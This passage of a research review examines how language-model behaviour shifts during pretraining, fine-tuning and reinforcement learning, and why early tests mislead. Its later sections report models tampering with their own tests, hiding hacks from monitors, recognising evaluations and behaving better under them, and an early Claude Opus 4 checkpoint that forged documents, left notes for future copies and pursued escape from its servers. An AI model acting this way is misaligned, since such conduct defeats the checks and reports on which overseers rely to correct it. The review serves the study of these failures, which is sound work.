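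BLiMP has 67 sets of pairs, and the table shows five. Muckatira and colleagues dropped 19 sets that the model mastered almost at once and 27 on which it never reached 80%. They removed others because the error had no short phrase around it, because too few pairs were exposed, or because the unexposed pairs never reached 80%. Of the six sets left, one, a second set on determiners and nouns, showed no delay in any run, and they left it out of the main analysis. None of the filters that left these six required the exposed pairs to lead, so five out of six is a fair success rate among sets where a delay could be measured, but it is weak evidence of how often such delays occur in general.

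These delays also come at the start of training. Two hundred million tokens is a tiny fraction of the trillions in a full pretraining run, and the loss was still falling, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600 and 4.00 at step 2,000. So the study shows that a model can learn a phrase before the rule behind it, but it doesn't show a change after a plateau.

The loss curve reveals little about particular skills. Accuracy on the determiner set in the table was 21% at step 100, well below guessing, then 28% at step 300 and 70% at step 500. On the "there" set, it was 59%, 52% and 60% at the same steps. The loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer could not have told from it that the model had just learned one skill but not the other.

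### What the average can hide

If a skill matters for only 1 token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by just 0.0004. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026, which is as much as 55 such skills would contribute. If the other 9,999 tokens got worse by 0.0004 each, the loss curve would stay flat while the model acquired the skill. A model can therefore learn a good deal during a loss plateau, provided that what it learns is rare in the text. But if the skill matters for 1 token in 50, the same improvement lowers the average by 0.08, which would be visible on the loss curve.

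Grammar is a common skill of that kind, and an older experiment did find a sudden drop in the loss itself. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) retrained BERT, a model that learns by filling in masked words, on books and Wikipedia. The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 in every run. As the drop began, some of the model's attention heads abruptly began linking words to their grammatical neighbors, such as a verb to its object. Accuracy on the BLiMP grammar test rose sharply soon afterward. When Chen and colleagues penalized this kind of attention throughout training, the model failed to develop the more complex grammatical abilities.

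They also tried applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps. That model did better than the ordinary one for some time, but its advantage was no longer significant after longer training. A developer who compared the two recipes in a pilot run could have chosen one whose lead later faded. The jump itself was sudden but not late, since it was over by step 30,000 of a planned million.

Chen and colleagues also call such jumps phase transitions, citing Olsson and colleagues (2022) for the term. Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Lv and colleagues (2025) studied a 162-million-parameter model and argued that language models learn to copy in a way that resembles grokking, with induction heads emerging during pretraining. However, copying is a narrow skill, and their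 model is very small by current standards.

### Scores that fall with more pretraining

The examples so far concern skills that models gain during training. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) looked for skills that models lose during pretraining, when only the amount of text changes. They tested Pythia, a family of open models, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens. They used 12 tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse than smaller ones.

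On five tasks, accuracy fell over the course of pretraining, and it fell faster in larger models. One of these tasks, Memo Trap, asks the model to write a famous quotation with a different last word, for instance to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". A model trained on more text gives "fonder" a higher probability, so the same learning that lowers the loss probably makes the model worse at the task. Two of the other tasks test whether the model gives a true statement a higher probability than a popular misconception, and accuracy on them may have fallen for a similar reason.

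Performance on three further tasks declined only in the largest model or the largest two. One of these tasks requires the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake or a wrong word. Across all the models, accuracy on this task rose with size and with training, but the 12-billion-parameter model, after being among the best, dropped fairly suddenly as training continued. A developer who had tested that model before the drop, or tested only the smaller models, would have had no reason to expect it. Michaelov and Bergen add that other researchers had since found similar declines in Anthropic models. On the sentence-copying task, only the largest Anthropic model, with 52 billion parameters, began to get worse.

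Michaelov and Bergen can't say how common such declines are, because they chose tasks on which they had reason to expect them. They also did only one training run for each model size, so a particular drop could be a quirk of one model. Their results do show that a model that scores well on a task at one checkpoint can score worse after more of the same kind of training, even while most of its other scores go up.

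### A base model that becomes harder to fine-tune

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues found a change that a developer who tests only the pretrained model would miss. They fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. They used the same method for every checkpoint but chose the best learning rate for each one separately.

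Springer and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, a model kept improving on every benchmark they tried until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one, by up to 3% on a test of instruction following and about 2% on a test of science questions. Its overall results were down to the level of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, late in pretraining. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining, though the losses were small.

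Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its parameters. They illustrate this with a small linear network that learns a set of patterns of decreasing strength, σ₁ > σ₂ > σ₃ and so on, one at a time and strongest first. Learning pattern n lowers the loss by σₙ². Then they disturb every parameter with random noise of variance γ², as a stand-in for fine-tuning. Each pattern that the network has learned gives the noise something more to distort, which adds 2dγ²σₙ to the loss, where d is the width of the network. The net effect of learning pattern n on the disturbed network is then at least

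$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

This is negative, meaning the loss falls, only when σₙ is larger than 2dγ². For example, if 2dγ² is 0.5 and the patterns have strengths 4, 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.2, the formula gives changes of −14, −3, −0.5, +0.04 and +0.06. The loss would fall with every pattern if there were no noise, but with noise, more training makes the disturbed network worse from the fourth pattern onward. Stronger noise moves this turning point earlier.

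Springer and colleagues saw the same pattern in real but tiny language models, with 15 to 90 million parameters. They added noise to the parameters or fine-tuned with a fixed learning rate, then measured loss on web text. As the amount of pretraining increased, this loss first fell and then rose. Fine-tuning with a smaller learning rate reduced the damage, but the models also learned less from the fine-tuning.

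These small models also helped with a weakness in the OLMo-1B result. OLMo's developers lowered the learning rate during the run, so a late checkpoint differs from an early one in both tokens and learning rate. In the small experiments, every model finished with its learning rate at zero, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) nevertheless attributes the increase to the falling learning rate, which it says leaves the model in a sharper region, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss more. Both explanations may be partly right, but which one dominates matters to a developer. If the learning rate is the main cause, a checkpoint from the middle of a run will look easier to fine-tune than the finished model, however many tokens the run contains.

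Other work supports the basic observation. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) fine-tuned OLMo checkpoints on school mathematics problems and found that longer pretraining can make the outcome of fine-tuning less stable. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) revisited OLMo-1B and found less degradation when fine-tuning switched gradually from the pretraining loss to the new one, or kept some pretraining text in the training data. So whether the decline appears depends partly on the fine-tuning method.

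Nobody has shown that the decline affects large models. Springer and colleagues did not see it in OLMo-7B under the same conditions, at up to 3 trillion tokens. But OLMo-7B had been trained on only about a seventh as many tokens per parameter as OLMo-1B, so it may not have reached the turning point. Some widely used small models are closer to that point in tokens per parameter. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, while OLMo-1B's decline began at roughly 2,500. This comparison assumes that tokens per parameter is the right measure, which the experiments don't settle. A developer can check for the problem with little compute by fine-tuning several checkpoints of a run in the same way and comparing the results.

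### The evidence that behavior settles

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* argues that grokking isn't a practical concern for developers of frontier models. Researchers have mostly seen it on small algorithmic datasets. On other kinds of data they had to induce it, usually by making the starting parameters far too large. When the paper appeared in 2025, attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. The paper adds that grokking looks dramatic partly because researchers plot accuracy, and that the loss curves of the same runs are less striking.

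This is a good reason not to expect a frontier model to go suddenly from failing at a task to mastering it after a million steps of apparent stagnation. The OLMoE and BLiMP studies don't contradict it, because neither found such a jump. But standard grokking requires near-perfect results on the training examples, which a model that reads its text once rarely has, so the definition partly guaranteed that grokking wouldn't be found in pretraining. The argument also doesn't cover scores that decline or models that become harder to fine-tune. And the paper notes that some qualities, such as performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, can keep improving after the ordinary validation score has leveled off.

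*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) has the most careful measurements on this side. Wilam followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes code, through 35 checkpoints from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens, with the learning rate held constant. Wilam used 24 curves to track the model's loss on 16 elements of Python where the grammar restricts the next token, such as the colon after "for x in y". Most of the curves fell during the first 84 billion tokens, or 4% of the training. Over the remaining 96%, 20 were flat, 4 rose and none fell. For this kind of behavior, then, a test at 4% of the run would have predicted most of the final results.

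The model's internals were still changing at the last checkpoint. For each of 169 elements of Python, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons (7,373) that responded most strongly to it, and all 169 sets were still changing. Wilam estimated measurement noise by drawing every set of test prompts twice, and noise did not explain the changes. Only 14% of the neurons in a typical set at 84 billion tokens were still in it at 2 trillion. Switching off the current set harmed the model more as training went on, but switching off the old set at the end of training did no clearly greater harm than switching off random neurons. Wilam had predicted that the sets would stop changing, and reports that the prediction failed.

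Other models provide some evidence of such late changes. Wilam describes a 2026 study of subject-verb agreement in Pythia, in which accuracy settled by step 2,000 but the attention heads responsible for it kept changing afterward.

Wilam's result also weakens one argument for late transitions. Li and colleagues observed that OLMoE's routes through its experts kept changing after the loss had settled, and they interpreted this as a sign of emerging generalization. But in OpenCoder, the neurons behind a behavior changed for almost the whole run while the behavior stayed the same, so internal change alone is poor evidence that a model is about to act differently. Such change still matters to a developer who locates the neurons for a behavior in an early checkpoint to monitor or suppress it, because by the end of training most of them would be the wrong neurons.

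The flat curves offer limited reassurance because the colon after a loop header is about the easiest thing a code model has to learn, so it is unsurprising that OpenCoder learned it early and kept it. The model's average loss on its training text was still falling over the same period, so it was learning something that the 24 curves don't capture. Wilam also checked three places where a program uses a variable name again, which are harder. The loss there leveled off too, but well above the lowest possible value, so the plateau didn't mean that the model had finished learning.

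Some curves also changed at the end, when OpenCoder's developers split off a branch at 1.57 trillion tokens and gradually lowered its learning rate. Within 100 billion tokens, 5 of the 24 curves fell, and 7 of the 23 that Wilam could compare finished below the floor they had held for most of pretraining. The developers changed the training data mix at the same time, so Wilam can't say which of the two caused the drops.

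## How can further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning change behavior that has already been tested?

Most of a model's scores change slowly late in pretraining, as OpenCoder's flat curves showed, but post-training can change the model much faster. It can bring out behavior that no earlier test revealed and undo behavior that had already passed testing. Reinforcement learning is more likely than fine-tuning to cause surprises, because the model produces the examples it learns from.

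### How a rare strategy spreads

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task, called rollouts, whereas the text used in pretraining stays the same whatever the model does. Once the model happens to find a strategy that scores well, each training step makes that strategy more common in the rollouts used for the next step.

A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the model uses some strategy in a share p of its attempts, and each training step multiplies the odds of that strategy, p/(1 − p), by a fixed factor g. After k steps,

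$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}=g^k\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Suppose a model uses a strategy in one attempt in 10,000, and each training step multiplies the odds of using it by 1.5. The strategy's share of attempts is 0.6% after 10 steps, 25% after 20, 53% after 23 and 95% after 30. A test of 100 attempts at step 10 would more likely than not contain no example of a strategy that the model uses in most attempts 20 steps later. In a real run, the factor changes during training, and what the model learns on one problem affects its behavior on others, but the curve often has this shape.

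Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a strategy until the model first uses it, and when that happens is partly luck. If each step contains 768 attempts, a strategy that the model uses once in 10,000 attempts will first appear after about 13 steps on average, and one that it uses once in a million will take about 1,300. A test of 500 attempts before training would very probably miss both, so a developer can't tell from a score of zero which of these waits to expect.

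### Success after hundreds of steps near zero

The slow start can hide useful abilities as well as harmful habits. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the factories, so the model can't have seen solutions in its pretraining text. One family of puzzles, with 742 training problems and 100 test problems, asked for a factory that accepts only robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colors. The model solved none of the test problems in 128 tries.

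Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on this family of problems. The reward was 1 for a program that passed every test case and 0 for anything else, so every attempt scored 0 and the rewards gave no signal about which attempts were better. Partial credit for each test case passed let the model improve, but progress stopped after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions. Sun and colleagues then used partial credit only as a warm-up and switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Its success rate then rose sharply, and by the end of training it solved nearly all of them.

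The initial test was fairly strong, since 128 tries per problem is far more than most benchmarks allow. It measured the starting model correctly but gave no indication of what about 550 steps of training would add. Tests during the 450-step plateau would have been just as discouraging.

Some plateaus last the entire run. On a harder family of puzzles, the same warm-up raised the partial-credit score slightly, but the rate of full solutions stayed at zero. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the warm-up with practice on other puzzles, using two sets of similar difficulty. One set involved matching patterns of colors, and the other involved treating the colors as digits of a number. The model that practiced on patterns mastered the target puzzles, while the one that practiced on numbers never got beyond a low success rate. The difficulty of the practice problems would not have predicted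 which model would succeed.

Sun and colleagues saw a similar jump in a second task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model trained on 6,000 problems, and its success rate stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to about 70%. Afterward it also solved 50 to 75% of slightly harder problems, but only a few percent of the hard ones. It still failed at problems that needed a different kind of solution.

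Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but unlike the division network, this model was still failing on its training problems before the jump. The Manufactoria puzzles are also deliberately artificial, because the researchers wanted problems that the model could not solve at first. They note that in a large mixed training set, easier problems would hide such a jump in the average score, and the model would see each hard problem too rarely to make progress on it. The experiment shows that a model can acquire an ability suddenly in reinforcement learning, but in a production run it might acquire the same ability more gradually, or never.

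### When more training lowers the true reward

A reward is usually a stand-in for what the developer wants. To train a chat model, for instance, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and train the chat model to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model makes mistakes, and a chat model trained against it for long enough will start to exploit them, which researchers call over-optimization.

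Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 series in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models to score well on the smaller reward models. At each stage, they could compare that score with the gold standard's score, which served as the true reward.

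They expressed the true reward as a function of how far the model had moved from its starting point. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one, it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the trained model gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model gives answers that the starting model would have found unlikely. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true reward in reinforcement learning followed

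$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The starting model scores zero by definition. The coefficient α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down later. The formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward is as follows.

| Distance d | True reward R(d) |
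|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 1.1 |
| 55 | −0.1 |

The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at d = e³, or about 20. The reward returns to zero at d = e⁴, or about 55. Without a penalty on divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. In a pilot run that ended at d = 10, the true reward would climb to 84% of its peak. A main run twice as long would end at the peak, and one five and a half times as long would end with a model no better than the one it started from.

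It is also hard to predict where the peak lies from the early part of the curve. If β is 0.2 instead of 0.25, the peak moves from about d = 20 to about d = 55, yet at d = 2 the two curves differ by only 4%, a difference that noise in a small test could easily hide. The score the model is trained to increase doesn't reveal the decline either, because in these experiments it kept rising while the true reward fell. To see the decline in a real run, a developer would have to keep collecting new human judgments.

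Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparison data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than guessing. The size of the language model mattered less. The only two sizes tested, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, reached their peak at almost the same distance, so in that case a smaller pilot would have found roughly the right place to stop. Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty for moving away from the starting model had about the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, though they suspected this depended on their training settings.

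Developers can also collect new human judgments and retrain the reward model during the run. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the distance into k equal rounds adds βd log k to the true reward. With the illustrative values, four rounds would move the peak in true reward from a distance of 20 to about 80. They did not test this and expected it to fail for very short rounds. The calculation suggests that a pilot with one fixed reward model may overstate the risk of a main run with regular updates.

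*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula to methods that train directly on preference data without a reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. The formula fitted well there too, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for the exact form of the decline is weaker than the evidence that a decline occurs.

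Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely train with a given amount of preference data. They proved that, in a simplified setting, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Beyond K ≈ log M, more optimization no longer helps and may do harm. Because the logarithm grows slowly, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a quarter. They checked the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the formula fitted well. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm without the square root did about as well.

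Aouad and colleagues generated thousands of answers and either picked the one the reward model scored highest or gave higher-scoring answers more weight. They did not train any language model on these rewards with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking the best answer does, so a limit found with one method can't be applied to the other. Both teams also used a gold model in place of people. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down if models became able to manipulate the reward deliberately.

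### Sharp shifts into reward hacking

The true reward declines smoothly in Gao and colleagues' formula, but it can also drop suddenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, a diabetic patient's blood sugar and the video game Riverraid, and measured the true reward. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents got a lower true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden.

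In one traffic simulation, the goal was to shorten commutes, but the reward was based on average speed. Small networks controlling a car on a highway ramp let it merge. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down for it. The average commute also rose, because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

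Pan and colleagues found this sudden shift by varying network size across separate training runs, so it is a reason for caution about small pilots more than about early checkpoints. They varied the length of training only in Riverraid, using a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose with the flawed one at first and then fell as training continued. Pan and colleagues list this flawed reward among those that caused no misalignment, apparently because nothing went wrong when they varied network size. Short runs at many network sizes could therefore have missed the problem.

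Pan and colleagues compared checkpoints from the first 1% of training with the checkpoint that earned the highest flawed reward. In most cases the flawed and true rewards were still strongly correlated in the later checkpoint, though less than in the early one, and reward hacking happened anyway. A developer who checks early in training that a reward tracks the intended goal will therefore tend to overestimate how well it tracks that goal later. Pan and colleagues also tried automatic detectors that compared each new agent's actions with those of a trusted one, but every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task.

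A language model's behavior can shift sharply within a single training run. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. A model earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed all the tests. Wu and Tang also let the models rewrite the function that ran the tests, but never suggested that they do so. Both models went through the same three stages in each of five repeated runs.

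In about the first 10 steps, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts, but the new tests still contained checks that their own code couldn't pass. Since this earned little reward, the models went back to solving the problems from about step 10 to step 25, but they weren't good enough to earn much reward then either. After about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing them with print statements that could never fail, and this strategy soon dominated. An evaluator at step 20 would have seen a model that had tried tampering with the tests, failed, and gone back to solving the problems, which looks like a good outcome.

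Wu and Tang traced the return of hacking to a lack of reward from honest solutions. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and didn't go back to tampering, but the weaker Llama model still went back to it. When they limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update, both models turned to tampering sooner. A pilot run on easy problems could therefore show no hacking even if the main run, on harder problems, ends with the model hacking.

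How often a model hacks before training does not reliably predict how soon hacking will become frequent. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems with loopholes, using 33 recipes and Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They recorded the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Some models that hacked more often before training took much longer to reach that step than models that had hardly hacked.

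The training recipe changed when hacking took over, even when the starting model was the same. Hacking took over sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem, and ordering the problems from easy to hard also made things worse. The timing varied by chance too, between runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues compared the median takeover step from five runs of a recipe with the median from five other runs of the same recipe, and the first was off by 24% on average. A developer therefore can't expect one pilot run to predict the takeover step precisely.

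Reward hacking can also carry over to other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a number puzzle with a loophole and then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Qwen3-8B's rate of reward hacking on HumanEval was 3% after supervised fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. The models had learned to override the program that checked their answers in the puzzle, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected outputs of the visible tests into their code, so testing only for the original trick would not have detected the hacking.

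All three of these language-model experiments deliberately left the loophole open. Wu and Tang say their set-up isn't meant to resemble a production system, where it would usually be simpler to remove the model's access to the tests. The results show how hacking spreads once a loophole exists, but not how often real training contains one. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 report from Anthropic that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to fix them. They also warn that penalizing the hacks a monitor catches can teach a model to hide its hacking. A falling rate of detected hacks late in training could then mean either that the model is hacking less or that the monitor is missing more of its hacks.

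### Misalignment after reward hacking

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also change in ways unrelated to programming. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They took a pretrained model, taught it ways to cheat through synthetic documents or prompts, and trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be exploitable. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests for misalignment. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and sometimes tried to sabotage AI safety work, although the training had not rewarded any of this.

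Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterward, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. A test for misalignment can therefore mislead by finding little, either because it is run before the model learns to cheat or because it uses chat prompts after the safety training.

This study is closer to real practice than those of Wu and Tang or Deng and colleagues because its tasks came from production training. But the experimenters chose tasks with known weaknesses and gave the model the knowledge to exploit them, which makes cheating far more likely than in a run that developers were trying to keep clean.

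Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning usually leaves a model's safety behavior largely unchanged. In 2026 research on Google's Gemini models, Engels and colleagues found that many safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than from later reinforcement learning (cited in de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*). If this holds for other developers' models, a safety test after supervised fine-tuning should predict a good deal about the finished model, unless the later training rewards cheating, as it did in Anthropic's experiment.

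### A model that increasingly recognizes tests

A model can also come to recognize tests more often during reinforcement learning. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over a run of reinforcement learning. The training aimed at capabilities and, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes, included nothing meant to reduce scheming.

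This weakens any comparison between an early test and a late one. Suppose a model deceives users in a share p of ordinary conversations and in a smaller share q when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes a share a of the tests. The measured rate of deception is

$$m=(1-a)\,p+a\,q$$

Suppose a model deceives users in 10% of the conversations it takes to be ordinary and 2% of those it recognizes as tests. When it recognizes 2% of test conversations, the test finds deception in 9.8% of them. If further training raises recognition to 20.6%, the test finds deception in 8.4%, although the model treats real users exactly as before. Deception in ordinary conversations could rise from 10% to 11.9% over the same period, and the test would show almost no change.

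These distortions are modest, but the estimates are based on the assumption that the model writes it down whenever it recognizes a test. If it often recognizes tests silently, the true values of a could be much higher. A rise in a from 10% to 60% would lower the measured rate from 9.2% to 5.2%, and a developer would probably conclude that training had made the model more honest. Leaving out the conversations in which the model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem, because those in which it silently recognizes one remain. It also changes the mix of conversations, leaving fewer of the obviously staged ones.

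It is less clear how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes experiments from 2025 in which reasoning about being tested caused a model to take fewer covert actions, so part of the apparent benefit of anti-scheming training may have come from the model recognizing the tests. But it calls the overall evidence mixed. It also describes a 2026 study in which fine-tuning on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer on safety benchmarks. The models showed no sign of awareness in what they wrote, so counting remarks about testing would not have detected the change.

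Spoken awareness doesn't always increase with further training. According to the same paper, researchers who followed the open model OLMo-3 through its training stages found almost none in pretraining. It increased with supervised fine-tuning, fell when the model trained on preference data, and rose again with reinforcement learning. Other researchers extended only the reinforcement-learning stage and saw the rate roughly double. A comparison between two checkpoints therefore depends on which training stages separate them, as well as how many steps.

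### Installed behavior that later training erodes

Further training can also remove good behavior that developers deliberately trained in, even when the new training data is harmless. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this on two versions of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that other researchers had trained to be less self-interested. Both versions had learned to apply a philosophy of impermanence in their answers by imitating answers from one of Anthropic's Claude models. Before that, one version had also been trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy, a step called midtraining.

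To measure self-interested behavior, de la Fuente and Conmy used scenarios in which a model acting as an agent can let a person die or copy itself to outside computers, and averaged the rates at which the models did so. They then continued training both versions on ordinary questions unrelated to the philosophy or the scenarios, with answers written by Qwen3-32B itself, and tested them at regular intervals.

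Both versions drifted back toward the original model's behavior. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of the improvement, and the version with midtraining had lost 39%. For example, if the original model misbehaved in 50% of the scenarios and the special training cut that to 10%, a loss of 88% would put the model back at about 45%, and a loss of 39% at about 26%.

Meanwhile, the harmless training restored the models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The special training had lowered those scores, probably because it used answers that another model had written. A developer who tracked only GPQA would have seen only improvement from the harmless training.

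The effect of training on ordinary questions depends on when they are added. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed them into the special training from the start, the model kept both its science scores and its good behavior. When they added the same kind of material afterward, the scores recovered but the good behavior eroded. Mixing in old material also reduced forgetting in the pretraining experiments of Qi and colleagues, though it protected general knowledge rather than a safety behavior.

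The researchers ran the erosion experiment with a single random seed, so another run could give quite different percentages. They describe the result as strong evidence of the direction but not a precise estimate. They had also installed the experimental behavior in an open model with one short course of training, and a developer's full safety training may hold up better. They tested only supervised fine-tuning and leave open whether such behavior would survive later reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities.

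## What have tests on several checkpoints of one frontier model found?

Developers of frontier models seldom publish results for more than one checkpoint of a model. The exceptions appear mostly in system cards, the reports developers issue with new models, and in the work of outside testers who received an early version and later a newer one. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 behaved much worse than the released model. An early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was probably weaker at attacking computer networks than the one that replaced it.

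### An early Claude Opus 4 that schemed more

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early checkpoint for sabotage and deception. Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation begins) with an instruction to pursue some goal "at any cost". Apollo reported that the checkpoint engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The checkpoint forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. It was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the checkpoint, even inside the company.

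Anthropic had seen much the same in its own tests. It attributed most of the behavior to the checkpoint's readiness to obey harmful system prompts. For example, when a system prompt cast early versions as a dark web shopping assistant, they ordered fentanyl and stolen identity data in simulations. While investigating, the developers found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They don't think this was the sole cause, and they needed several changes to the alignment fine-tuning to fix the problem. The system card also compares early and released versions on other behaviors.

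| Behavior | Early checkpoints | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Helping an app sell sham medical products | Complied almost every time | Back to the much lower rate of earlier Claude models |
| Giving harmful answers when the user writes the opening words of the answer | Serious weakness | Slightly worse than earlier models |
| Stating its goals when testers press for them | Varied goals, including ending human civilization | Usually harmless goals |
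| Inventing details from published fictional scenarios about misaligned AI | Sometimes | Mostly gone |
| Continuing an escape from Anthropic's servers that it believes it has begun | Present | Still largely present |

The last row shows what happened to a behavior that ordinary training barely penalized. Anthropic added a targeted fix only near the end of training.

Apollo's tests were accurate, but they would have been far too pessimistic as a forecast of the released model, because Anthropic changed the rest of the training in response to them and to its own findings. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether deception fades by itself as training continues. It's also unclear how much Apollo's results would have improved, because Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model. Anthropic believes the final model schemes about as much as other deployed models,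 based on its own automated audits of similar scenarios.

Anthropic ran classifiers over the reasoning the model wrote during training and found deception in 0.15% of outputs. Results were similar at earlier stages, when the model was behaving more erratically. Anthropic took this as evidence against a coherent hidden goal. But the reasoning came from training tasks, and because the dataset of harmful system prompts was missing, those tasks probably gave the model few occasions for the behavior Apollo saw.

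Outside testers receive different kinds of checkpoints for different models. According to *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its assessments, Apollo tested near-final checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 in early 2026. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, it compared a representative final checkpoint with earlier checkpoints and older models, and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm from scheming. The summary doesn't include scores for individual checkpoints.

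### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated attack. The simulation, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the first checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished the attack before. The checkpoint could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems.

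A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do.

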